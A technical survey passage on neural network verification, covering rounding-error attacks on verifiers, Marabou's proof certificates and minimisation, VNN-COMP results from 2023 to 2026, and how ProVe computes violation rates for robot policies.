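Jia and Rinard showed that such errors are easy to exploit. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes and then looked for images on which MIPVerify wrongly claimed that no small change could alter the label. The search has three steps:

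1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. At this point, lowering the brightness by less than one part in ten million makes the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the correct label closest to losing. The two highest scores are now almost tied.
3. Make tiny random changes to the pixels, of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ each, until rounding errors in the running network tip the balance.

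Jia and Rinard found altered images that the network misclassifies even though they stay within the limits that MIPVerify checked. They found such images for several ways of running the network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on both ordinary and graphics processors. Rounding errors differ between these setups, so each needs its own search.

The attack shows that a complete verifier's "no violation" verdict can be false for an ordinary trained network. It doesn't show that the networks are fragile in general, because the scores in these cases are nearly tied. One could require the correct label to win by more than the largest possible rounding error, but someone would first have to calculate how large that error can be.

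An attacker who can also design the network can more easily cause a wrong verdict. Jia and Rinard designed networks that produced wrong results from CROWN, the bound propagation method that Marabou also uses. Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver, as Szász and colleagues explain. Such attacks matter if, for example, a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

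### The Farkas lemma

Marabou is a large program that changes often, so checking all of its code is close to hopeless. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) instead made Marabou record why each branch of its search failed.

Every failed branch ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. These are the equations $Av = 0$ and the bounds $l \le v \le u$, including any bounds that the case splits have added. The certificate for such a branch is a list of weights $w$, one per equation. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives a single new equation,

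$$
w^\top A v = \sum_j c_j v_j = 0.
$$

Any solution of the original equations must satisfy this one too. But suppose that the largest value the sum can take within the bounds is negative:

$$
\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j u_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j l_j < 0.
$$

Then the sum can never be 0, and the branch contains no solution. The Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them takes a long simplex run.

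Each row of the simplex tableau is a weighted sum of the original equations, so Marabou can get the weights just by keeping track of them as the rows change.

### A worked example

In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues use a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs. In this report's notation, it computes

$$
b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad b_2 = 2x_2 + x_3, \qquad y = f_2 - f_1,
$$

and each ReLU has Marabou's auxiliary variable $a_i = f_i - b_i$, which is never negative. The query asks whether $y$ can be $-2$ or less. Marabou splits on the first ReLU. In the active branch, $a_1$ has an upper bound of 0, and these weights prove that no solution exists:

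| Equation | Weight | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$ | 1 | $x_1 - x_2 - b_1$ |
| $2x_2 + x_3 - b_2 = 0$ | −1 | $-2x_2 - x_3 + b_2$ |
| $f_2 - f_1 - y = 0$ | −1 | $-f_2 + f_1 + y$ |
| $f_1 - b_1 - a_1 = 0$ | −1 | $-f_1 + b_1 + a_1$ |
| $f_2 - b_2 - a_2 = 0$ | 1 | $f_2 - b_2 - a_2$ |

All the $b$ and $f$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$
x_1 - 3x_2 - x_3 + a_1 - a_2 + y = 0.
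$$

The left side is largest when $x_1 = 1$, $y = -2$ and everything else is 0. Its value is then $-1$, so it can never equal 0.

The inactive branch, where $f_1$ is 0, needs only the third equation, with a weight of $-1$. This gives $-f_2 + f_1 + y = 0$, which is impossible because the left side is at most $-2$.

### The proof tree and bound lemmas

The two lists of weights form the leaves of a proof tree, and the split on the first ReLU is its root. A larger query gives a larger tree, with one internal node for every split. A checker confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU and that the weights at each leaf produce a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose its splits or found the weights.

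Some of Marabou's deductions are not weighted sums of equations. In the example, $b_2 = 2x_2 + x_3$ cannot be negative, so the second ReLU must be active and $a_2$ must be 0. The bound on $b_2$ follows from an equation and the input bounds, but the value of $a_2$ also depends on how a ReLU works. The certificate stores such a deduction as a bound lemma, which here contains the weights that prove $b_2 \ge 0$ and the rule that derives $a_2 \le 0$ from it. Marabou uses eight such rules for ReLUs.

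Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of every step would use too much memory. For bounds that follow from equations, Isac and colleagues therefore store only one list of weights per current bound and update it whenever the bound changes. The list always refers to the original equations and to the bounds set by the query, the splits or earlier lemmas, so the checker can skip the intermediate steps. The tree can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

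### The first certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Their checker accepted all but 77 of the leaves, or more than 99.99%.

The success rate per query was lower, because a single bad leaf means the whole verdict is unproved. The checker fully accepted the proofs of 97 queries, or 86%. Most of the others had only a few bad leaves, but one query had many, probably because of numerical problems specific to it.

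cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, then showed that all 77 leaves were UNSAT, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusion for these leaves but recorded faulty reasons. This suggests using a fast verifier for the full query and a slower, more exact solver for the few pieces that fail the check. Using cvc5 for full queries isn't practical. When Isac and colleagues later tried it on ACAS Xu for the PICID paper, it solved none of the queries within two hours.

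Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time. This figure understates the slowdown, because Isac and colleagues compared Marabou with and without proof recording after turning off several of its bound propagation methods in both versions. They had to do this because the certificates did not yet support those methods.

### Shorter proofs

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, even with 16 GB available. Much of that memory held bound lemmas that the final proof never used.

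The remedy is to work backwards from each contradiction to find the lemmas it depends on. A contradiction uses only the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients in the final sum and the lower bounds of variables with negative coefficients. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the procedure keeps the lemma and examines its proof in the same way. In the worked example, neither leaf uses the upper bound of $a_2$, so the procedure can drop the lemma $a_2 \le 0$.

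A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose the largest possible value of the final sum is $-2$, and replacing one lemma's bound with the original, looser bound would raise it to $-1$. The sum would still be negative, so the proof works without the lemma. The procedure starts with the lemmas that contribute least and stops before the sum reaches 0.

For ACAS Xu, the first step alone cut the average number of weight lists in a proof from about 302,000 to 59,000. The second reduced it to 53,000, and the average checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds. With the first step, Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any query, and it proved 107 queries UNSAT instead of 82. Adding the second step reduced this to 104, because the extra analysis uses some memory and time.

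Across six benchmarks, a version of the second step that favours removing lemmas with many dependencies shortened proofs by 37% to 82%. It made solving 7% to 20% slower on all but one benchmark.

### A formally verified checker

The original checker is a C++ program that uses rounded numbers, so it could also make mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker, Imarabou, written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic.

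Proofs in Imandra show that if the Imarabou checker accepts the weights at a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also show that the two branches of a ReLU split together cover every case, and that all eight ReLU rules are valid. The step that combines these results into one theorem, that Imarabou accepts a complete proof only if the query is UNSAT, was left for later.

The extra certainty makes checking much slower. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, both checkers accepted every proof, but Imarabou took about 106 seconds per proof and the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove, so a faster version may be possible.

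### PICID

Isac and colleagues built PICID on top of Marabou to produce proofs that don't depend on a checker made by their own group. PICID writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers, and an existing program called Carcara checks them with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other tools can translate Alethe proofs for proof assistants such as Isabelle.

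PICID divides the search between two programs. CaDiCaL, the SAT solver that Elsaleh and colleagues also connected to Marabou, tracks the ReLU phases and the learned clauses. Marabou handles the equations and bounds, and selects the next split when CaDiCaL requests one. The final proof combines CaDiCaL's reasoning about phases with Marabou's lists of weights.

The proofs also make the search faster. When a branch ends in a contradiction, PICID uses the same analysis that shortens proofs to find the splits that caused it, and puts only those splits in the conflict clause. In the active branch of the worked example, the only bound that came from a split is $a_1 \le 0$, so the clause rules out the first ReLU being active. The clause is trivial with one split, but if a branch is 40 splits deep and only three of them caused the contradiction, the clause rules out every other branch that contains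 those three.

Marabou checks that a list of weights gives a contradiction before writing it down. If the list doesn't, PICID marks that step as a hole in the proof, so the user can see that it still needs a proof from elsewhere.

The table shows the results without parallel solving. The times are averages over the queries that PICID found UNSAT, and the last four columns group those queries by proof outcome.

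| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Queries | UNSAT | Solving (seconds) | Checking (seconds) | Accepted | Holes | Rejected | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 95 | 631 | 503 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 64–198 | 20 | 8 | 128 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 1,080 | 246 | 165 | 67 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 540 | 209 | 367 | 18 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

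PICID gave 558 UNSAT verdicts, and about 90% of them had a fully checked certificate. Carcara finished checking the proofs for 504 verdicts and fully accepted 500. The other 54 verdicts came from preprocessing, which produces no proof. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid, which is correct for the proofs that Carcara finished checking but excludes those 54 verdicts.

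PICID wrongly returned UNSAT on one Cersyve query, for which Marabou found a violation. The proof had holes, which marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred, so a user who insisted on a complete proof would not have been misled. Carcara also rejected the proofs of two other Cersyve queries. The Cersyve networks are among the smallest in the table, so numerical problems can occur even with small networks.

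PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs without learning clauses, on UNSAT queries that both could solve. With 16 processor cores, PICID decided 155 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries within the 90-minute limit for each. The best verifiers in the 2026 competition, running on graphics processors, needed less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu query. PICID is slower partly because it doesn't use methods such as DeepPoly, whose results are harder to turn into detailed proofs.

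NeuralSAT, another verifier that produces proofs, does use such methods. It found 135 of the ACAS Xu queries UNSAT, more than PICID did, but only 58 of its proofs passed their check within the time and memory limits. Its checker relies on a mixed-integer solver with rounded arithmetic, so a proof it accepts is weaker evidence than one that Carcara accepts.

### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to handle larger networks is to prove the property for a simplified network and then show that the result carries over to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates with two parts. One part proves that the simplified network has no violation, and the other proves that its possible outputs include every output of the original network on the input region. Together they show that the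 original has no violation either.

The simplification removes hidden nodes with similar ranges and replaces their effect on the next layer with an interval. In one example, three nodes have the ranges $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$, and feed into the output with weights 1, 1 and $-5$, so their total contribution lies between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$. The simplified network drops all three and lets the output's constant term take any value in that interval. Marabou can handle this by treating the constant as an additional input.

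If the simplified network has a violation, running the original network on the same input shows whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the method restores some detail to the simplified network and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expected this to give shorter proofs, but they presented it as work in progress and had not yet tested it.

### What certificates leave uncovered

Marabou starts recording its proof only after preprocessing, when it has already read the network, merged variables and removed ReLUs whose phases are fixed. If it makes a mistake in any of these steps, it solves the wrong query, and the certificate can be a valid proof about that query. Isac and colleagues leave proofs of the preprocessing for future work.

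A certificate also can't show that the property is the right one. Katz and colleagues' mistaken rule about "clear of conflict" happened to produce counterexamples, which drew attention to it. A mistake that produces no counterexamples is harder to notice. For example, if a typo sets an input's lower bound above its upper bound, the input region is empty. The query is then UNSAT for any network, and a checker will correctly accept the proof.

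The remaining gap is between the exact arithmetic of the proof and the rounded arithmetic of the deployed program. Because of rounding, the program's result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order, or exact arithmetic, will prove that the output is 1, even if the deployed program uses the first order and outputs 0. On parallel hardware, the order may change from one run to the next.

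Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. The real-number version of such a network is harmless, so a verifier can correctly prove that version safe while the deployed one misbehaves. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires someone to plant the hidden behaviour and to know how the network will run, so Jia and Rinard's nearly tied images are more relevant to networks from a trusted source.

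To close the gap, a verifier would have to check the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder computationally, and they know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a possible alternative because a proof can then include a firm limit on the rounding error.

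## How large a network can be verified, and how does Marabou compare with other verifiers?

The largest network in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has 138 million parameters (weights and constants). In 2026, one verifier proved all 18 properties that the competition set for this network, but only two of the 13 competing verifiers could prove anything about a network with 275 parameters.

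### Why size alone does not decide difficulty

The table shows seven of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report on. The last two columns give the number of queries decided by α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which finished first and third overall.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
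| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Time limits differ, from about half a minute per query for the drone controller to 20 minutes for VGG16, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the number of parameters predicts very little about how hard a network is to verify.

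What matters more is how many ReLUs remain undecided after bound propagation, since only these may need case splits. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, exploits this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. To see how this is possible, take a node whose input $b$ always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active and outputs $b$, but one could replace it with

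$$
\max(0, b - 2) - \max(0, 2 - b) + 2.
$$

This also equals $b$, but now there are two ReLUs and the bounds determine neither phase.

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can cut a small input space into pieces. Dividing every input range into eight parts gives 64 pieces for a lattice network with two inputs and 32,768 for ACAS Xu. For an image with 3,072 inputs, the number of pieces has more than 2,700 digits. This helps explain why five tools could decide every lattice network query, even though each query covers the whole input square.

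The size of the input region can matter as much as the network. The VGG16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 12 of the 18 properties in less than 18 seconds each, but four others took about 17 or 18 minutes. The network was the same every time, so the difference came from the properties. The drone queries cover ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states instead of small changes to one input, which is probably why such a tiny network is hard to verify.

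Training also makes a large difference. Certified training uses computed bounds as part of the training objective, so that the finished network is easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of such networks, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. These are his results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images:

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Timeouts |
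|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 658 |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 1,433 |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 134 |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 132 |

Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts in the first pair and had no effect in the second. Verification timed out less often on the networks trained for larger input changes, even though their input regions were four times as wide in every direction. Training for larger changes also made the networks much less accurate.

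### How VNN-COMP works

The competition has run every year since 2020. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related queries with time limits that should total no more than six hours. The competing teams vote on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half of the teams form the regular track. The rest form an extended track. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final queries.

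The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), or one with fewer cores and a GPU.

A tool's points (10 per correct verdict, −150 per wrong one) give it a benchmark score of

$$
100 \times \frac{\text{the tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points}},
$$

or 0 if its points are negative. The final score adds these up, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

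A tool loses points for a wrong proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, because nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. Two benchmarks address this weakness. One turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and the other hides counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

### Marabou in 2023 and 2024

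Marabou finished second in VNN-COMP 2023 and first among the verifiers that used only a CPU. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), Marabou entered ten benchmarks, including VGG16 and the vision transformers.

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou came third out of eight in 2024, with 751.0 points. α,β-CROWN won with the maximum of 1,200. PyRAT, which also ran without a GPU that year, came second with 1,000.8. The organisers later corrected for output-format problems in two other tools, which moved NeuralSAT up to second place and Marabou down to fourth.

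The results for individual benchmarks show where Marabou fell behind:

| Benchmark (2024) | Queries | Marabou: proofs | Marabou: counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 134 | 45 | 139 | 47 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 59 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 22 | 134 | 24 | 134 |
| Indoor object recognition | 100 | 46 | 7 | 91 | 7 |
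| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 30 | 117 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 43 | 131 | 43 |

Marabou was almost as good as the winner at finding counterexamples, even in large image networks. It was also competitive at proving properties of smaller or simpler networks, but it proved none for the deep convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Marabou also received 403 penalties, 402 of them on a benchmark of small text classifiers. The organisers count wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples together. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries in this benchmark and found violations in 659. Marabou correctly reported 375 of those violations, so at most 284 of its penalties could have come from the rest. At least 118 were therefore for claiming a violation of a property that holds. The 402 penalties lowered Marabou's total in the final ranking by only 62.5 points, because a benchmark score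 cannot fall below 0.

More seriously, Brix and colleagues report that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on the vision transformer benchmark, which it entered in 2023 but not in 2024. Marabou computed bounds and then passed the query to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when a counterexample was expected.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Marabou has not entered since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. That year the number of wrong answers depended heavily on how the organisers treated rounding, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The tools received 62 penalties in total with no tolerance for rounding, and 495 with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, which made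 more counterexamples valid and so contradicted more of the other tools' claims that a property held. Most of the 495 penalties went to SobolBox, which samples inputs and can report that a property holds without proving it.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reported a proof.

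The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. These are the top five tools and the best one without a GPU:

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries decided | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
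| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

SuperSimple never splits a query, so nearly half of the competition can be solved without case splits. Vibecheck's two developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, and it came close to beating a verifier based on years of research.

The 13 tools received 1,135 penalties in total. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Many of the remaining penalties came from the text classifiers, where NeuralSAT received 86 and nnenum received 54.

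Penalties probably miss some errors. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's perfect result is surprising because it decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on the transformer benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

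α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsolved, and 199 of them came from six image-classification benchmarks. The vision transformers made up 77 of these and CIFAR-100 another 40. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose hidden nodes output only $-1$ or 1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for 45 queries, but no tool proved a single property.

### Branch-and-bound on a GPU

α,β-CROWN, like Marabou, computes linear bounds and splits ReLUs when the bounds are too loose. This is called branch-and-bound. The main difference is that α,β-CROWN usually does without a linear solver and puts its effort into improving the bounds themselves.

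The "α" refers to the lower line of an undecided ReLU. DeepPoly uses either $f \ge 0$ or $f \ge b$, but $f \ge \alpha b$ is valid for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the $|x|$ network with $x$ between $-1$ and 2, this gives

$$
y \;\ge\; \alpha_1 x - \alpha_2 x = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x.
$$

DeepPoly's choice, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, proves only that $y \ge -1$. Moving the two slopes closer together raises the bound, which reaches the exact value, 0, when they are equal. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, improving them step by step in much the same way that neural networks are trained. The slopes at every step give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

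The "β" refers to splits. Suppose $f = \max(0, x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 2, and the search assumes that the ReLU is active. Then $f = x$, but the minimum of $x$ over the whole interval is still $-1$, because the calculation ignores the assumption that $x \ge 0$. To include it, α,β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of $x$:

$$
f \;\ge\; x - \beta x, \qquad \beta \ge 0.
$$

This holds wherever $x \ge 0$, and $\beta = 1$ gives the correct minimum of 0. In a larger network, every split has its own $\beta$, and gradient ascent adjusts the $\beta$ values and the slopes together.

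These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many branches at once. Simplex is much harder to run in parallel because it performs a long series of pivots, each of which depends on the previous ones. α,β-CROWN also derives extra constraints from branches it has already ruled out, an idea related to conflict clauses. For small networks, it can pass the query and its tight bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

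Other leading tools combine similar techniques. NeuralSAT adds clause learning in the style of a SAT solver. PyRAT encloses the reachable values in zonotopes, which are shapes that keep track of how nodes depend on each other. Making a verifier faster can weaken its guarantee, however. PyRAT's developers say that it protects against rounding errors on a CPU, but they don't claim this for the GPU that they used in 2026.

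### The largest networks and the first transformers

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition. The next largest are image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of which contain vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of the 21 queries about these networks, which are much easier to verify than their size suggests because they have only five inputs.

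The separate vision transformer benchmark is closer to ordinary image recognition, but its networks have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly. The designers kept the networks small and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one to make verification feasible.

Results about text need similar care. In the text-classifier benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, so the proofs don't cover the language model.

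### When a general constraint solver is the better choice

For a standard robustness query about a large image network, a GPU tool such as α,β-CROWN is the better choice. Marabou is more useful for unusual queries. Bound propagation works most naturally when each input has its own range, but a simplex solver can also handle linear constraints that tie several inputs together, such as the limits on exaggeration in the Decima queries, without loosening them. Marabou also makes sense for small networks when no GPU is available, or when the user needs a proof certificate.

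Marabou 2.0 can run out of time on queries that it can express. In one family of Wu and colleagues' tests, it reached the one-hour limit on at least 17 queries, though it used no more than about 60 MB of memory on each.

Marabou's advantage in flexibility is also shrinking. Two of the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmarks were available only in the more expressive VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and α,β-CROWN decided all 100 of their queries.

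## What does ProVe compute, and how?

A policy network picks the action with the best score, so verifying a policy usually means showing that one score is higher than another. ProVe checks this with plain interval arithmetic. It computes a range for each score, and where the ranges overlap, it cuts the input region into smaller boxes and repeats the computation. It also adds up the volume of the boxes where the network violates the property to get the violation rate. The highest score is the best in ProVe's robot policies and in the examples below.

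### Comparing two scores

Corsi and colleagues write a decision property as

$$
x_0 \in [a_0, b_0] \,\wedge \dots \wedge\, x_n \in [a_n, b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_i < y_j,
$$

so the input region is a box with one range per input. Their example is a drone that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, on a scale where 1 means a metre or more. If the obstacle on the right is within 0.07 metres and the other three directions are clearer than that, turning right must score lower than turning left. They assume that 0.07 metres is the shortest distance from which the drone can still turn away at full speed.

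To test the property on a box, ProVe computes a range $[a, b]$ for $y_i$ and a range $[c, d]$ for $y_j$. If $b < c$, then $y_i < y_j$ at every point of the box, so the property holds. If $a > d$, the property fails at every point. Otherwise the ranges overlap and the test is inconclusive.

Ranges can overlap even when one score is always higher. Suppose $y_i = x$ and $y_j = x + 0.2$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The ranges are $[0, 1]$ and $[0.2, 1.2]$. Both are exact, so they can't be tightened, but splitting the input box into smaller pieces does help. On a piece of width $w$ that starts at $a$, the first score is at most $a + w$ and the second is at least $a + 0.2$, so the test succeeds once $w$ is below 0.2. Three rounds of halving give eight pieces of width 0.125, and ProVe can prove the property on each.

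Corsi and colleagues say this overlap is why earlier interval tools could not handle decision properties directly. That is fair for tools that return only a separate range for each output. But Wang and colleagues describe how Neurify, the verifier that ProVe's developers chose for comparison, keeps a linear formula for the bounds of each score and subtracts one formula from the other. In the example, $(x + 0.2) - x = 0.2$, which is positive everywhere, so no cut is necessary. Reluplex queries can also compare outputs directly.

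Many of ProVe's properties forbid an action, for example "if there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right". Such a property holds if some other action scores higher at each input, though it need not be the same action everywhere. A box is safe if the forbidden action's upper bound lies below the lower bound of at least one other action. For the whole box to count as a violation, the forbidden action's lower bound must lie above the upper bounds of all the other actions. Corsi and colleagues use such properties to check that a robot arm with 12 possible actions never rotates a joint beyond its limit. In lmarza's *ProbVerNet*, a software collection for several of ProVe's successors, such a property consists of only the input box and the forbidden action's number.

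### Cutting the region

The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Cut every remaining box in half along one of the inputs.
2. Compute a range for each score on every half.
3. Mark each half as proved, violated or undecided.
4. Remove the proved and violated halves, record the size of the violated ones, and go back to step 1 with the rest.

It stops when no undecided boxes remain. A minimum step size $\varepsilon$ ensures that this happens eventually.

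For the $|x|$ network with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, a cut at 0 again lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1. If the output is one action's score, this is enough to prove that it stays below the score of another action that always scores 1.2. The cut doesn't have to be at the kink to help. If $x$ is between $-1$ and 2, cutting at the midpoint, 0.5, lowers the upper bound from 3 to the exact value, 2.

This works for any ReLU network because the network's output changes at a bounded rate, so the error of interval arithmetic shrinks as the boxes get smaller. A single cut may still achieve little. In an example from the ProVe paper, one cut narrows a range only from $[6, 56]$ to $[8, 54]$.

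Tighter bounds would need fewer cuts. Wang and colleagues measured the output ranges of three digit classifiers and found that plain intervals were about twice as wide as those from Neurify's method, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$
\frac{u}{u - l}\, b \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(b - l).
$$

For the $|x|$ network on the same region, these lines give the exact range, 0 to 1, without any cut.

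Corsi and colleagues chose plain intervals anyway, partly because they work with any activation function that never decreases, and partly because they thought the tighter methods were hard to run in parallel. The second reason turned out to be wrong, since Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, combined Neurify's relaxation with GPU computing to measure violation rates, and α,β-CROWN computes even more elaborate bounds on a GPU.

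### Violation rate and safe rate

Let $X$ be the input region of a property, $V$ the part that ProVe has marked as violated and $P$ the part it has proved. With $|\cdot|$ for volume, the violation rate $v$ and the safe rate $s$ are

$$
v = \frac{|V|}{|X|}, \qquad s = \frac{|P|}{|X|}.
$$

In the ProVe paper, with its reversed use of SAT and UNSAT, $V$ is $X_{\text{UNSAT}}$ and $P$ is $X_{\text{SAT}}$.

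As an example, let one action score $x$ and another always score 0.7, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The property is that the first score stays lower. It fails for every $x$ above 0.7 (and at 0.7 itself, where the scores tie), so the true violation rate is 30%. These are the results after each round of cuts:

| Round | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Undecided piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 to 1 |
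| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 68.75% | 28.125% | 3.125% | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

In round 2, for instance, the piece from 0.75 to 1 lies above 0.7, so ProVe marks it as violated. The piece from 0.5 to 0.75 contains 0.7, where the scores are equal, so it stays undecided. With further rounds, the violated share approaches 30% and the proved share approaches 70%.

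If the bounds are valid and the boxes cover the whole region, the true violation rate lies between $v$ and $1 - s$. After round 2, it is between 25% and 50%. The rates $v$ and $s$ add up to 100% only when nothing is undecided, although Corsi and colleagues call them complementary. A computed violation rate of 0% therefore doesn't prove the property by itself. In round 1, for example, $v$ is 0% even though 30% of the region violates the property.

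Some properties fix an input at a single value. For the robot arm, the angle of one joint is exactly at its limit, so the region has no volume in the full input space. The rate is then only meaningful as a share of the space formed by the other eight inputs.

### The 2020 forerunner

Both rates first appeared a year before ProVe, in work on a tool called SFV ("semi-formal verification"). In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) already cut the input region into boxes and compared the scores on each. When a task had several properties, they averaged the rates, so a policy that never violates one of two properties but violates the other on 20% of its input region has a violation rate of 10%.

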